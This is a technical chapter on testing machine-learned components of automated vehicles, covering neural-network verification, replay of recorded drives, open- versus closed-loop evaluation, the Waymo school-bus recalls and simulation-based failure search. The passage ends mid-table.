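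The set of inputs that a driving requirement covers is usually impossible to define. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues examined a network from Audi that turns a camera image directly into the next point and direction for the car to follow. They wanted to prove that the network never suggests steering to the far left when the road bends to the right, but nobody can define "the road bends to the right" in pixels. If the proof allows every possible image, the tool always finds counterexamples, but they are textureless images that no camera on a road would record.

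Cheng and colleagues therefore start the proof at an inner layer close to the output. They train a small second network to detect from this layer's values whether the road bends to the right. The tool then only has to analyse the small network and the last few layers of the Audi network. It searches for any combination of values in the inner layer for which the small network's output is a right bend and the Audi network's output is the far left. An image can affect both outputs only through that layer, so if no such combination exists, no image can produce these two outputs together.

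Allowing all combinations of neuron values would again produce unrealistic counterexamples. Cheng and colleagues recorded the range of values each neuron produced on the training images and allowed only values within those ranges. A neuron's range might be −0.1 to 0.6. Separate ranges were often too loose, so they also recorded the largest and smallest differences between the values of neighbouring neurons.

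The proof therefore assumes that every image on the road produces values within these ranges. A monitor in the vehicle checks this assumption by comparing the values for each frame with the recorded limits. If a neuron with the range above reaches 0.7, the monitor raises a warning, because the proof doesn't cover that frame. The warning can also mean that the training data are incomplete or that the car has left its ODD.

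Given these assumptions, and with data from one stretch of the A9 motorway in Germany, they proved that the network never suggests steering far left on a right bend. They could not prove that it never suggests going straight, which is the more likely mistake. The method failed earlier for some other conditions, such as traffic in the next lane. The small network did hardly better than chance on these, probably because the last layers no longer contain information that the steering output doesn't need.

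The proof also depends on the small network being right. If the first layers mistake a right bend for a straight road, the small network will probably miss the bend too, since it reads the same inner values. The proof then doesn't cover that image, and the monitor may not detect anything unusual. Cheng and colleagues therefore reduce the guarantee to a probability of 1 − γ, where γ is the share of all images in which there is a right bend that the small network misses. They also require the Audi network to behave safely on the training images that the small network misses.

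This way of counting can make the result look better than it is. Suppose 10% of images show a right bend and the small network misses 2% of those. Then γ is 0.2%, and the guarantee covers 99.8% of all images but only 98% of the right bends. For a claim about right bends, the relevant figure is 98%, which the tester has to estimate from a labelled sample.

### How large a network the tools can handle

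The 2026 competition included several tasks that resemble vehicle perception. Ladner and colleagues describe them along with the overall results:

- The traffic-sign networks classify cropped images of 30 to 64 pixels on each side. They use simplified arithmetic with weights of +1 and −1, and have between 0.9 and 1.8 million parameters. The 45 tasks are based on three images per network.
- The object detector is a reduced version of YOLO, the family of detectors that Hawkins uses. Its images measure 52 by 52 pixels, and it passes if at least one box still identifies the same object after the change.
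- The largest image classifier, VGG16, has 138 million parameters and takes 150,528 numbers per image. Its 18 tasks range from changes to one pixel to changes to all of them.
- In the camera-motion tasks, the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a fraction of a thousandth of a degree. A car at 50 km/h moves 1.4 metres between two frames at 10 frames a second.

The reduced YOLO takes 8,112 numbers per image, about 340 times fewer than the 720p camera described earlier produces. These tools can therefore check whether small networks, or parts of larger ones, are robust to small, exactly defined changes in their input. Proving a full-size sign detector robust to fog is far beyond what the competition tested.

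The best tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main part of the competition, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 and found a counterexample in 1,182. This share depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Almost a third of the tasks concern small text classifiers with 30 inputs. On 60 tasks for image classifiers, which the organisers had selected to include very hard cases, it solved 38.

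Verification tools have faults too. The organisers counted 94 wrong or unsupported answers from the tool in fourth place and one from the winner. The tools also model the network in exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a result very close to a limit can depend on the software that runs the network. A team that relies on a proof should repeat it with a second, independent tool and run every counterexample through the real network.

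### Disturbances that nobody listed

The main objection to robustness testing is that a network can withstand every disturbance on the tester's list and still fail under one that isn't on it. There is good evidence for this. One of the speed-limit networks that Paterson and colleagues tested was fairly robust to haze but performed poorly when the contrast changed, although both disturbances alter brightness over the whole image. Sahu and Carlan's result for artificial snow, a condition missing from MLR2, is another example.

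CV-HAZOP is a more systematic list of 1,470 things that can go wrong in computer vision, ordered by light source, air, object, camera and algorithm. Hu and colleagues used it and found that 954 of the entries concern changes to a single image. They then searched two software libraries for matching filters, left out those without a continuous scale and kept one per entry, which left eight filters. Most of the checklist therefore remained untested in their study. A developer can at least go through the remaining entries and record whether each can occur in the ODD and, if so, which test covers it.

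Worst-case proofs cover every change within their limits, including changes no one has thought of. But fog, snow and glare change images far more than those limits allow, so the proofs mainly rule out unexpected failures from tiny changes, such as slight sensor noise.

Testers can also measure how well robustness carries over to new disturbances. The team leaves several kinds out of training and development, such as snow, dirt on the lens and a cracked windscreen, and tests the network on them only at the end. If the network copes with all of them, it is more plausible that it will cope with others. If it fails on two out of three, the list of disturbances used in development is too short. As with other test data, the team can use these disturbances only once. The team should test combinations in the same way, because a network that tolerates haze and glare separately may fail when both occur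 together, even at lower levels.

The remaining protection is to detect unfamiliar inputs while driving, either with the image checks in Hawkins's pre-processing or with a monitor like the one Cheng and colleagues propose. Such a monitor needs its own test on the disturbances that the team held back. Suppose the network misses 30% of signs in snow and the monitor warns about nine in ten of these misses. Then only 3% of signs are missed without a warning. But if the monitor also flags 5% of ordinary frames, a camera with 10 frames a second will produce a false warning every two seconds on average, and the vehicle can't stop or slow down for each one.

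## Replaying recorded drives, and what replay cannot show

In a scenario replay, engineers feed new software the sensor data of an earlier drive, in the original order and with the original timing. The traffic, weather and light are real, and engineers can repeat the test after every software change. But the recorded car's route is fixed, so the new software's decisions cannot change the sensor data that follows.

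### Running a replay

The tester first selects recordings. A random sample of drives gives an estimate of how often the software fails, while a fixed collection of difficult drives and earlier failures shows whether an update has broken something. Each recording must begin well before the event of interest, because many components depend on past images. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) tested three steering networks. One of them, Chauffeur, uses the previous 100 images, which cover five seconds of driving at 20 frames a second.

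Next, the tester restores the timing and calibration. If the car was travelling at 50 km/h and the replay delivers its lidar scans a tenth of a second late relative to the camera images, the two sensors' distances to a stop sign differ by 1.4 metres. If the replay software assumes that the camera points one degree further left than it did, the calculated position of a sign 80 metres away shifts sideways by 1.4 metres. Either error alone exceeds the 1.2 metres that SR3 allows, and the tester would blame the network for it.

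To catch such mistakes, the tester runs the old software on the recording before running the new version. If the output differs from what the car recorded on the road, something is wrong with the replay. Running the same version twice also shows how much the results vary when the software hasn't changed, for example because parallel programs don't always finish in the same order.

The new version then runs on the same data, and the tester compares its output with the labels and with the old version's output. Comparing the two versions needs no labels, so it can cover far more driving. A person only has to look at the places where the versions disagree, but this misses every error the two versions share.

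Finally, somebody sorts the differences into improvements, new errors, wrong labels and changes in timing, such as a sign that the new version detects three frames later. Whether that delay matters depends on how far away the sign was.

Some software changes can't be tested by replaying a recorded drive. If the car stored only the old network's bounding boxes, there are no images for a new network to process. And if the update changes how the camera sets its exposure, the recorded images still have the old exposure.

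### Cases that the old model got right

A team has to replay its whole collection of recorded drives after each model update, because retraining can change every weight in a network. For example, a team that adds images of snow to the training data may find that the network now misses signs in low sun. When programmers correct one line of ordinary code, by contrast, they can often work out which functions the change affects.

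Suppose the collection contains 10,000 difficult approaches to stop signs. The old model misses 100 of the signs and the new one misses 80. The new model may have found 50 signs that the old one missed, but missed 30 that the old one found. At each of those 30 junctions, a car that used to stop might now drive through.

Because both models ran on the same recordings, the tester can set aside the 9,920 approaches on which they agree. If the models were equally good, the other 80 would split at least as unevenly as 50 to 30 by chance about 3% of the time. Treating the two totals as if they came from separate test sets would raise that figure to about 13%. Pairing the results makes the test more sensitive, provided the approaches are independent.

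A rule that forbids any new error would block almost every update. But accepting every update that improves the total is too lenient, because the 30 new misses may have a common cause. If 12 of them are signs seen against low sun, the network has a new weakness that doesn't show up in the total. A reasonable compromise is to block the release if the new model fails any case on a short list, such as failures that have already happened on the road, and to require an explanation for every other new miss.

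Because developers train on images similar to its failures, this collection can't also supply the failure rate for the safety argument.

### When the recording no longer fits

Replay becomes a problem once the new software would have driven differently. If its acceleration differs from that of the recorded car by a constant Δ*a*, the distance between the two positions after a time *t* is:

$$\Delta s = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta a\,t^2$$

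Suppose the new version brakes at 4 metres per second squared where the old one kept its speed. After two seconds, the car would be 8 metres behind its recorded position. A sign that is 30 metres away in the recording would be 38 metres from the braking car and look about a fifth smaller. The software keeps receiving images from a car that didn't brake, so it may respond by braking even harder.

The same formula gives the time for which a replay remains usable. If the tester accepts a position error of 1.2 metres, the limit in SR3, a difference in acceleration of 4 metres per second squared reaches that limit in 0.8 seconds, and a difference of 0.5 reaches it in 2.2 seconds.

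Some results remain valid even after the new software first gives a different command from the old version. Each image is still a real photograph with a correct label, so the tester can keep counting how often the network finds the sign. The moment of that first difference is also a valid result, because until then both versions would have been in the same place. The replay can't show what happens next, including whether the car stops before the line.

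Tests of planning software often avoid the problem by putting the car back on its recorded path at every frame. The planner proposes a path from there, and the tester compares it with the one the human driver took. Because no mistake can last longer than one frame, these tests hide errors that build up gradually.

### Reactive traffic and new viewpoints

Suppose a car follows 15 metres behind the test vehicle, both at 50 km/h, and the new software brakes at 4 metres per second squared. If the following car repeats its recorded movement, it hits the test vehicle after 2.7 seconds. A real driver would have braked, so we learn little about the new software from this collision. One remedy is to let the other road users react to the test vehicle.

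The tester can replace the recorded movement with a model of a driver. If the modelled driver reacts after one second and brakes equally hard, the car stops about a metre short of the test vehicle. If the driver reacts after 1.5 seconds, the car hits it. Whether the new software passes therefore depends on the reaction time assumed for the other driver, so the tester should run the scene with a realistic range of values.

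Reactive traffic solves only part of the problem, because the camera images still come from the recorded car's position. If the new software only brakes in its lane, the tester can approximate the correct view by choosing each image by position instead of time, since the recorded car passed through the same position a little earlier. At 50 km/h and 10 frames a second, the images are 1.4 metres apart, so the nearest one is at most 0.7 metres away. This works for a stop sign, which doesn't move, but pedestrians and other cars appear where they were at the earlier moment. If the new software steers to one side, no recorded image fits.

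Re-rendering can supply the missing view. Software builds a three-dimensional model of the scene from the recorded images and lidar scans, adjusting it until pictures rendered from the recorded positions match the real ones. It then renders a picture from the new position. The picture becomes less reliable as the new position gets further from the recorded path. If a parked van hid a pedestrian throughout the recording, the model has no information about them, so the picture leaves them out or shows invented detail.

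A re-rendered picture can look convincing and still affect the network differently from a photograph. A team can check for this by driving the same road twice in different lanes, building the model from one drive, rendering the views of the other and comparing the network's output on the rendered and real images. The comparison has to be repeated for each network. Ul Haq and colleagues made a similar comparison with an ordinary simulator, matching 92 simulated drives with stretches of a real drive that had similar steering. For two of their networks, the average steering errors on simulated and real images were within 2.5 degrees of each other in more than 95% of the pairs. For another network, Chauffeur, the figure was only 66%. The 2.5-degree tolerance was generous, since it was also the largest average error a network could have and still pass their open-loop test.

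Adding reactive traffic and re-rendered images turns a replay into a closed-loop simulation that starts from a recording. This simulation needs the same checks as any other.

### Three steering networks, tested both ways

The main experiment by Ul Haq and colleagues measured how often open-loop and closed-loop tests give different verdicts. They tested three networks, Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda, from a public competition that the online school Udacity held in 2016. Each network takes images from a front camera and outputs only a steering angle.

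Ul Haq and colleagues described driving scenes by 32 attributes, such as the type of road, the weather and the car's speed. They generated 90 scenarios, enough to include every possible pair of attribute values. In the open-loop test, a simulator produced the images and calculated the correct steering angles from the course of the road. A network passed if its average error was below 2.5 degrees. In the closed-loop test, the network steered the simulated car and passed if the car stayed within about a metre of the centre of its lane.

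The numbers of scenarios with each combination of verdicts were:

| Network | Passed both | Passed only open-loop | Passed only closed-loop | Failed both | Verdicts differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 | 45.5% |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 | 63.3% |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 | 60.0% |

Of the 152 disagreements, 150 were failures the open-loop test missed. In the other two, the car stayed close enough to the centre only because the road was short. For all three networks, the rank correlation between the steering error and the distance from the lane centre was below 0.5.

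In one scenario, the network's error was below one degree in every image, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the centre of the lane. A simple calculation gives a similar result. If a car with 2.7 metres between its axles holds its front wheels one degree too far to the right while travelling 22.5 metres, it drifts about 1.6 metres sideways. If the error alternates between left and right, the car stays roughly on course, but the average size of the error is the same. The open-loop score leaves out the direction of the error, which matters most here.

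A network can correct a drift if it detects that the car is off-centre. But people usually drive near the centre of the lane, so recordings of their driving contain few images from anywhere else. A network trained on these recordings may therefore make larger errors as the car moves away from the centre. An open-loop test on similar recordings won't reveal this, because they also contain few off-centre images.

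The percentages depend on the thresholds. Ul Haq and colleagues derived the 2.5-degree threshold from a car that drifts one metre in 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h. Those figures fit a car that travels in a straight line 2.5 degrees off course. But a constant steering error makes the car follow a curve, and if the angle is that of the front wheels, an error of about 0.6 degrees causes a one-metre drift in the same time. The open-loop test was therefore probably too lenient. Ul Haq and colleagues report that halving the limit changes the counts but not the conclusion that open-loop testing is too optimistic.

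The networks also drove poorly, failing 224 of the 270 closed-loop runs (83%). Of the 194 runs that passed the open-loop test, 77% failed in the closed loop, so an open-loop pass was very weak evidence that a run would pass in the closed loop. An open-loop failure was a better predictor, since 74 of those 76 runs also failed in the closed loop. But even a randomly chosen run would have failed 83% of the time. For a good network, an open-loop failure may be a much less reliable warning.

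Ul Haq and colleagues then looked for conditions under which the open-loop test, which needs fewer resources, would be enough. They used more than 700 scenarios and around 350 hours of simulation. Their best rule for predicting when the two kinds of test would agree was right only 71% of the time, so they concluded that open-loop results couldn't safely replace any of the closed-loop tests. They do expect open-loop testing to be sufficient for a component whose output doesn't move the car, such as one that only warns the driver, because its errors can't accumulate through the car's position.

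### Whether component scores predict driving

The disagreement rates come from three old networks that only steer, and they shouldn't be applied to a stop-sign detector, whose errors feed back differently. If the detector misses a distant sign, the car keeps moving, so the sign gets larger and the next image is usually easier. A steering error can lead to a less familiar image and then a larger error. Component scores should therefore predict driving better for the detector than for the steering networks, at least until the car reaches the point where it has to brake.

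The correlation between open-loop and closed-loop results also depends on how errors are scored. Ul Haq and colleagues describe a 2018 comparison by Codevilla and colleagues that also found only a weak correlation. It improved when the test data included images from cameras facing 30 degrees to the left and right, and when the score averaged the size of the errors instead of their squares. Squaring gives a few large errors more weight than many small ones, but in the example above, small errors in the same direction pushed the car out of its lane.

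Open-loop scores remain a problem for current end-to-end networks, because the benchmarks that *TrafficSignBench* criticises only compare a planned path with an expert's. Suppose the expert stops one metre before the line. A plan that stops three metres before it and a plan that stops one metre beyond it are both two metres off, but only the second breaks the law.

A planner that ignores the camera can also have a low average error. In an invented example, 95% of the frames show steady driving on a straight road. A planner that always continues at the current speed and heading is off by 0.1 metres in those frames and by 4 metres in the rest, an average of about 0.3 metres. A planner that responds to every sign but is off by 0.3 metres in every frame has about the same average error.

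It is still unsettled whether simple error counts or safety-weighted scores for detectors better predict driving performance. A team can check this for its own network by scoring ten versions, testing how well the vehicle drives with each, and seeing whether the better-scoring versions also drive better. If they don't, the score is unsuitable for deciding which version to release.

### A recall over stopped school buses

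In December 2025, the robotaxi company Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles because some of them had driven past stopped school buses. Waymo gives its account in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form that manufacturers file with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

Waymo's software included a feature to keep its cars from obstructing priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, the software sometimes classified a Waymo car that was stopping or had stopped for a school bus as obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm extended. The feature had caused no known problem of this kind before the release.

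Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September. Its fleet monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events found the cause. Waymo installed an urgent update in all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. By then, police or school authorities had issued 12 citations for this behaviour, but there had been no collisions.

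This requirement was precise. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that displays its stop signals and to remain stopped. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent to Waymo about an earlier incident, likewise describes a failure to "stop and remain stopped". A test that ends as soon as the car stops cannot check whether it remains stopped.

The recall report doesn't describe the tests that Waymo ran before the August release, so what they missed can only be inferred. Failure to detect the bus wasn't the cause, and the software would probably have passed a test like the one for SR1. A new prediction method can be more accurate on average and still give a wrong answer in the one situation where another feature acts on that answer. The report doesn't specify whether the predictor was a learned component, but the same thing can happen when a team retrains one. Finding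 such a fault requires a test of the combined software, with a pass criterion that covers the entire stop.

Replay could in principle have found this failure. In recordings where the old software had waited correctly, the car stood still, so the images remained valid for the new software until it decided to move, and that decision would have been the failure. The difficulty is having enough recordings. Waymo's chief safety officer spoke of thousands of school-bus encounters a week, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. If there were 3,000 a week, the 12 citations in about eight weeks amount to one citation per 2,000 encounters. At that rate, a replay of 300 randomly chosen encounters would have had a 14% chance of including at least one failure, and about 6,000 encounters would have been needed for a 95% chance. The true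 failure rate was probably higher, since the first known case led to no citation. Selecting encounters in which another vehicle seemed to be waiting would also have improved the odds.

### From the failure to a regression test

After a failure like this, engineers should add the recording to the regression collection. They first confirm that the faulty version drives off again when run on the recording, then check that the corrected version stays where it is.

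But the engineers can't use the recording to confirm that the corrected car waits long enough. The recorded car drove past the bus, so from that moment the images don't show the view from a stopped car. To test the rest of the stop, the engineers need a re-rendered view from the waiting position, a closed-loop simulation, or a staged scene with a real bus.

The test also has to cover more than one street on one morning. The engineers can vary the number of lanes, the direction the bus faces, its lights and the behaviour of the traffic behind. The pass criterion is always that the car, once stopped, must not move until the bus has switched off its red lights and retracted its stop arm.

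Waymo's update changed the order of priority, so that avoiding an obstruction no longer outweighs staying stopped for the bus. Two later recalls also involved driving decisions. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says that a Waymo car on a faster road might detect a flooded lane and slow down without stopping. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes cars that entered motorway construction zones at speed because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both. For such faults, a regression collection needs scenes in which two rules conflict, with the correct priority written down beforehand.

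### Violations after the update

*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the Austin school district had documented 23 violations by late January 2026, some of them after the recall. Atlanta's schools had counted nine since May 2025, three months before the faulty release. Any that happened before that release must have had another cause.

The best-documented later case also involved a mistake by a remote assistant. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for an oncoming school bus with flashing red lights and extended stop arms. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. These are preliminary findings from the US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board, in *Automated Driving System-Equipped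 Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

A regression test based on the September failure could pass without revealing this weakness, because the car may have had its priorities right and still acted on a wrong answer. A replay has to include the assistant's reply, which is an input to the system. Testers can also replace it with a wrong, late or missing reply, but they then have to decide what the car should do when the reply contradicts its cameras. A car that always ignored the assistant could stay stuck behind a broken-down bus whose lights won't switch off, so a better requirement may be to ask a second person before moving.

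Waymo also collected new data in early December, when the school district provided seven buses from different manufacturers for tests with two Waymo cars, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. In a statement quoted in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, Waymo described the work as collecting data on "various light patterns and conditions." These tests can reveal a light pattern that the software misclassifies, but they are far too few to show that the failure rate is low.

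On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had fixed the defect. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. If its cars still met 3,000 school buses a week, they would have had 60,000 encounters over 20 school weeks without a citation. If those encounters were independent, the citation rate would be below one in 20,000 at 95% confidence, which is a tenth of the rate estimated for autumn 2025. The rate of violations could be higher, because a car that illegally passes a bus without a camera may never receive a citation.

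## Closed-loop simulation: finding failures and checking the simulator

Once new software brakes or steers differently from the recorded car, a replay no longer shows what the cameras on the car under test would record. A closed-loop simulator calculates where each command moves the car, renders the next image from that position and feeds it to the software, many times a second. Testers can therefore run situations that no recording contains and that would be too dangerous to stage, such as a child running into the road. But the simulator relies on models of the road, the other road users, the sensors and the brakes, and any of these models may be wrong.

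### One scenario at four levels of detail

Engineers commonly describe a driving scenario at four levels. Take a pedestrian who steps into the road from behind a parked van:

- The functional scenario is a description in ordinary language, like the sentence above.
- The abstract scenario expresses the same content in terms that a computer can process, but without numbers. A van stands at the edge of the car's lane, and a pedestrian starts behind it, hidden from the car, and walks across the lane.
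- The logical scenario adds parameters with ranges. The car drives at 30 to 50 km/h, the pedestrian walks at 1 to 2 metres per second and comes into view when the car is 10 to 40 metres away.
- The concrete scenario has one value for each parameter, such as 40 km/h, 1.2 metres per second and 16 metres.

A simulator can run only concrete scenarios, but the ranges in the logical scenario limit which failures the tests can find. With these ranges, no test will include a child who runs at 4 metres per second.

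To let a computer judge a run, the tester turns the requirement into a margin, a number that is positive if the run meets the requirement and negative if it doesn't. If the car must always stay more than half a metre from the pedestrian, the margin is:

$$\rho = \min_t \, \text{dist}(t) - 0.5$$

Suppose the car needs half a second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. From 40 km/h, it stops after 14.4 metres, which is 1.6 metres short of the pedestrian's path, so the margin is about 1.1 metres. From 45 km/h, it would need 17.4 metres to stop, so it hits the pedestrian and the margin is −0.5 metres. From 50 km/h, the margin is also −0.5 metres, although the car hits the pedestrian at about 29 km/h instead of 16 km/h. To distinguish between these two collisions, a tester has to add the impact speed to the margin.

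Signal temporal logic, the notation of the stop-sign rule given earlier, gives a margin for more complicated requirements. "Always" takes the smallest value over the time interval, and "at some time" takes the largest. "And" takes the smaller of two margins, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. Under the stop-sign rule, a car that rolls over the line at a steady 1.1 metres per second gets a margin of −1.0, because the rule allows less than 0.1. This margin is a speed, but other parts of the same rule give distances, so the tester should rescale the parts. Otherwise, the part with the largest numbers will dominate the result.

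### Choosing which tests to run

The obvious method, a grid that tries every combination of a few values per parameter, soon needs too many runs. In *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2019) simulated a scene much like the one with the van, in which a pedestrian walks out in front of a parked car. They varied 13 parameters, including both speeds, the model of the parked car, and the red, green and blue values of its paint and of the pedestrian's clothes. With five car models and only three values for everything else, a grid would need 2,657,205 runs. Each of their runs took 40 seconds, so the grid would take more than three years on one computer.

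They used combination tests instead, an extension of the pairwise method described earlier. In only 195 runs, their tests covered every combination of values for any three of the four parameters they considered most critical, and for any two of the others. Combinations matter because a detector's errors often depend on several features at once. In one scene, the network detected a pedestrian in white trousers but missed the white car beside the pedestrian. When they swapped the car for another white model, the network detected the car but missed the pedestrian.

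Combination tests use only a few values per parameter, so they can miss a failure that lies between those values. Random sampling can reach any value in the range. If it draws values at their real frequencies, it also gives a failure rate for the scenario, which is useful when combining results into a claim about the vehicle. But random sampling is slow to find rare failures. If a car fails only when each of three parameters falls within a particular 5% of its range, the failures take up one part in 8,000 of the space, and 1,000 uniformly random runs have an 88% chance of missing them all.

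A search uses the margin from each run to choose the next one. Simulated annealing, the method in Tuncali and colleagues' study, works like this:

1. Run a concrete scenario and calculate its margin.
2. Change some of the parameters a little at random and run the new scenario.
3. If the margin has fallen, continue from the new scenario. If it has risen, usually go back, but sometimes continue from the new scenario anyway, so that the search doesn't get stuck at a local low point. Do this less and less often as the search goes on.
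4. Stop when the margin is negative or the budget has run out.

In the van scenario, the search might start with a margin of 3 metres, find that a faster car reduces it to 2, and then find that having the pedestrian appear later reduces it to 0.4. This works only if the margin changes gradually. A requirement that the network detect the pedestrian gives the search little guidance, because the result is either yes or no. Using the network's confidence instead often helps.

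### Searching scenes instead of pixels

*VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) describes an open-source toolkit of the same name that applies such searches to whole driving systems. The toolkit varies features of the scene, such as the position and colour of a car, and the simulator turns them into images. Searching over a handful of features is far easier than searching over millions of pixel values, and it doesn't waste runs on images that no camera would record.

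VerifAI offers several ways to choose the next scene. Random sampling ignores earlier results. The cross-entropy method shifts sampling towards the scenes that came closest to failure, and Bayesian optimisation builds a statistical estimate of the margin and updates it after every run. A monitor calculates the margin. VerifAI stores the failures in a table with one column per feature, so that engineers can look for what the failures have in common.

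In one example, a car had to drive around a broken-down vehicle and the traffic cones in front of it. A neural network estimated the distance to the cones, and the car began to change lanes when they were less than 15 metres away. Dreossi and colleagues required only that the car keep a minimum distance from the cones and not overshoot when changing lanes. The search found that the network missed the cones when the broken-down vehicle was orange, so the car changed lanes too late and hit the vehicle.

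The requirement concerned only distances, and the simulator's record of where the cones stood served as the oracle, so nobody had to define a traffic cone in terms of pixels or label an image to find this failure. This is an advantage when requirements are fuzzy, although somebody still had to decide what the simulated cones look like.

### Sensor, vehicle and combined requirements

A tester can check the same simulated runs against requirements at several levels. Tuncali and colleagues used three requirements for the pedestrian scene, with a camera as the only sensor. The vehicle must not collide with anything. The camera system must detect a visible object within a set time. A collision must not follow shortly after a period in which the system failed to detect a visible object or badly misjudged its position.

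They first ran the 195 combination tests and calculated all three margins for each. Then, for each requirement, they started from the runs that had passed most narrowly and searched for further violations in up to 300 more simulations:

| Requirement | Violations in 195 combination tests | Further violations found by search |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle: no collision | 67 | 5 |
| Sensor: timely detection | 65 | 8 |
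| Combined: no collision soon after poor detection | 67 | 12 |

A run can violate the combined requirement only if there is a collision. Since both counts are 67, every collision in the combination tests must have followed a period of poor detection. At least two of these runs met the sensor requirement, perhaps because the camera system detected the pedestrian in time but got their position wrong. Testing only for timely detection would have missed those cases.

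The combined requirement doesn't show that the poor detection caused the collision. Engineers can test whether it did by repeating the run with the true positions in place of the network's output. If the car still hits the pedestrian, better detection would not have prevented the collision.

The search found 5 collisions in 300 runs, far fewer than the 67 that the combination tests found in 195, but it began only where those tests had found nothing. The study doesn't compare the search with 300 random runs, so its benefit in this scene remains unclear. In another scene, where an oncoming car ran a red light, a search needed 58 simulations to find a collision that followed a perception error. The system's estimate of the other car's position was wrong, so it predicted no collision and braked too late.

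### What a failure proves

A failure in simulation proves that this software violates the requirement in this simulator with these parameter values. That refutes a claim that the software always passes in the simulator. Before changing the software, the team still has to find out whether the failure matters on the road.

A collision found by a search may have been unavoidable. Tuncali and colleagues warn that a search whose only objective is to produce collisions will steer other road users into the car. Their pedestrian scene shows how easily a collision can be unavoidable. The car was 1.4 seconds from the pedestrian when the pedestrian was directly in front of it, and it could be travelling at up to 30 metres per second (108 km/h). If the car starts braking at that moment, at 8 metres per second squared, it can stop in time only if it was travelling below 81 km/h. The tester should either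 limit the ranges of the scene's parameters or exclude cases in which an ideal driver would also have crashed.

The failure may also come from the simulator, for example when the network classifies a badly drawn pedestrian as a lamp post. Tuncali and colleagues trained their network further on images from their simulator, which should reduce such errors. But their results apply to a network adapted to simulated images, and a network for real roads may fail in different situations.

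A search that finds no failures proves much less than one that finds a failure. Tuncali and colleagues point out that no general algorithm can decide whether every possible run of such a system has a positive margin. The search may have stopped at a local minimum or run out of time. The zero-failure formula doesn't apply either, because a search doesn't draw its runs independently from a fixed distribution. The tester can report only how extensive the search was and the lowest margin it found.

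### Comparing simulated runs with real ones

According to the review *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a simulator can mislead engineers in two ways. If it is easier for the driving system than the real world, it hides failures and creates false confidence. If it is harder, it raises false alarms, and engineers spend their time on faults that exist only in the simulator.

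How accurate the simulator must be depends on how the team will use the results. If the team only wants ideas for track tests, a false alarm wastes an hour on the track. If it counts a simulated pass as evidence of safety, someone could be killed when the simulator passes a vehicle that would fail on the road.

To check the simulator, the team stages the scenario on a test track with a dummy pedestrian and records the speeds, positions, light and timing. The team then enters these values into the simulator, runs the same software and compares the simulated results with the track results at four points.

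The team can first compare the sensor data, such as the brightness and sharpness of the images or the number of lidar points on the dummy. But, as with re-rendered pictures, a close resemblance isn't enough.

The team then compares the outputs of the learned component. For the stop-sign network, a useful measure is the distance at which it first detects the sign. If this distance is 62 metres on the track and 75 metres in the simulator, the simulated car has nearly a second more to react at 50 km/h.

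Simulated vehicle motion needs to be compared with the real car's motion, even if the simulated perception matches. In the van scenario, the simulated car braked from 40 km/h and stopped 1.6 metres short of the pedestrian's path. If the real brakes respond 0.2 seconds later than the simulated ones, the real car travels another 2.2 metres and hits the pedestrian. In a run where the simulated car stopped 10 metres short, the same delay would not cause a collision.

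Finally, the team compares the verdicts from the simulator and the track. Suppose the real car fails in 9 of 100 matched pairs, and the simulator predicts 4 of those failures, misses 5, and predicts 6 others that did not happen on the track. The verdicts agree in 89 pairs, but a simulator that always predicted a pass would agree in 91. The team should therefore report missed failures and false alarms separately.

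Both cars should repeat each test several times, because the variation between repeated runs limits how closely any single pair can match.

### From a simulator to a test track

The comparison in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) used a real car running Apollo 3.5, the January 2019 version of Baidu's open-source driving software. Its findings on simulator accuracy are now out of date, but it is still a clear example of how to do such a study.

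Fremont and colleagues simulated a car turning right at a junction while a pedestrian crossed, stopped partway and then walked on. They varied when the pedestrian started (after 7 to 15 seconds), how far the pedestrian walked before stopping (4 to 7 metres) and how long the stop lasted (1 to 3 seconds). They ran 1,294 random cases in a detailed digital copy of a test site in California. They counted a run as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the centre of the pedestrian, which happened in 2% of the cases.

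They chose seven cases for the track: two unsafe ones, three that had passed but lay close to unsafe ones, and two that were clearly safe. A battery-powered pulley system moved a pedestrian dummy, and a person started it by hand when a countdown ended. Setting up took about eight people half a day, and around 25 runs took another half day. The 23 runs that they evaluated came out as follows:

| Case | Smallest distance in simulation | Smallest distances on the track | Unsafe track runs |
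|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe 1 | 2.2 m | 2.1 to 6.2 m | 2 of 4 |
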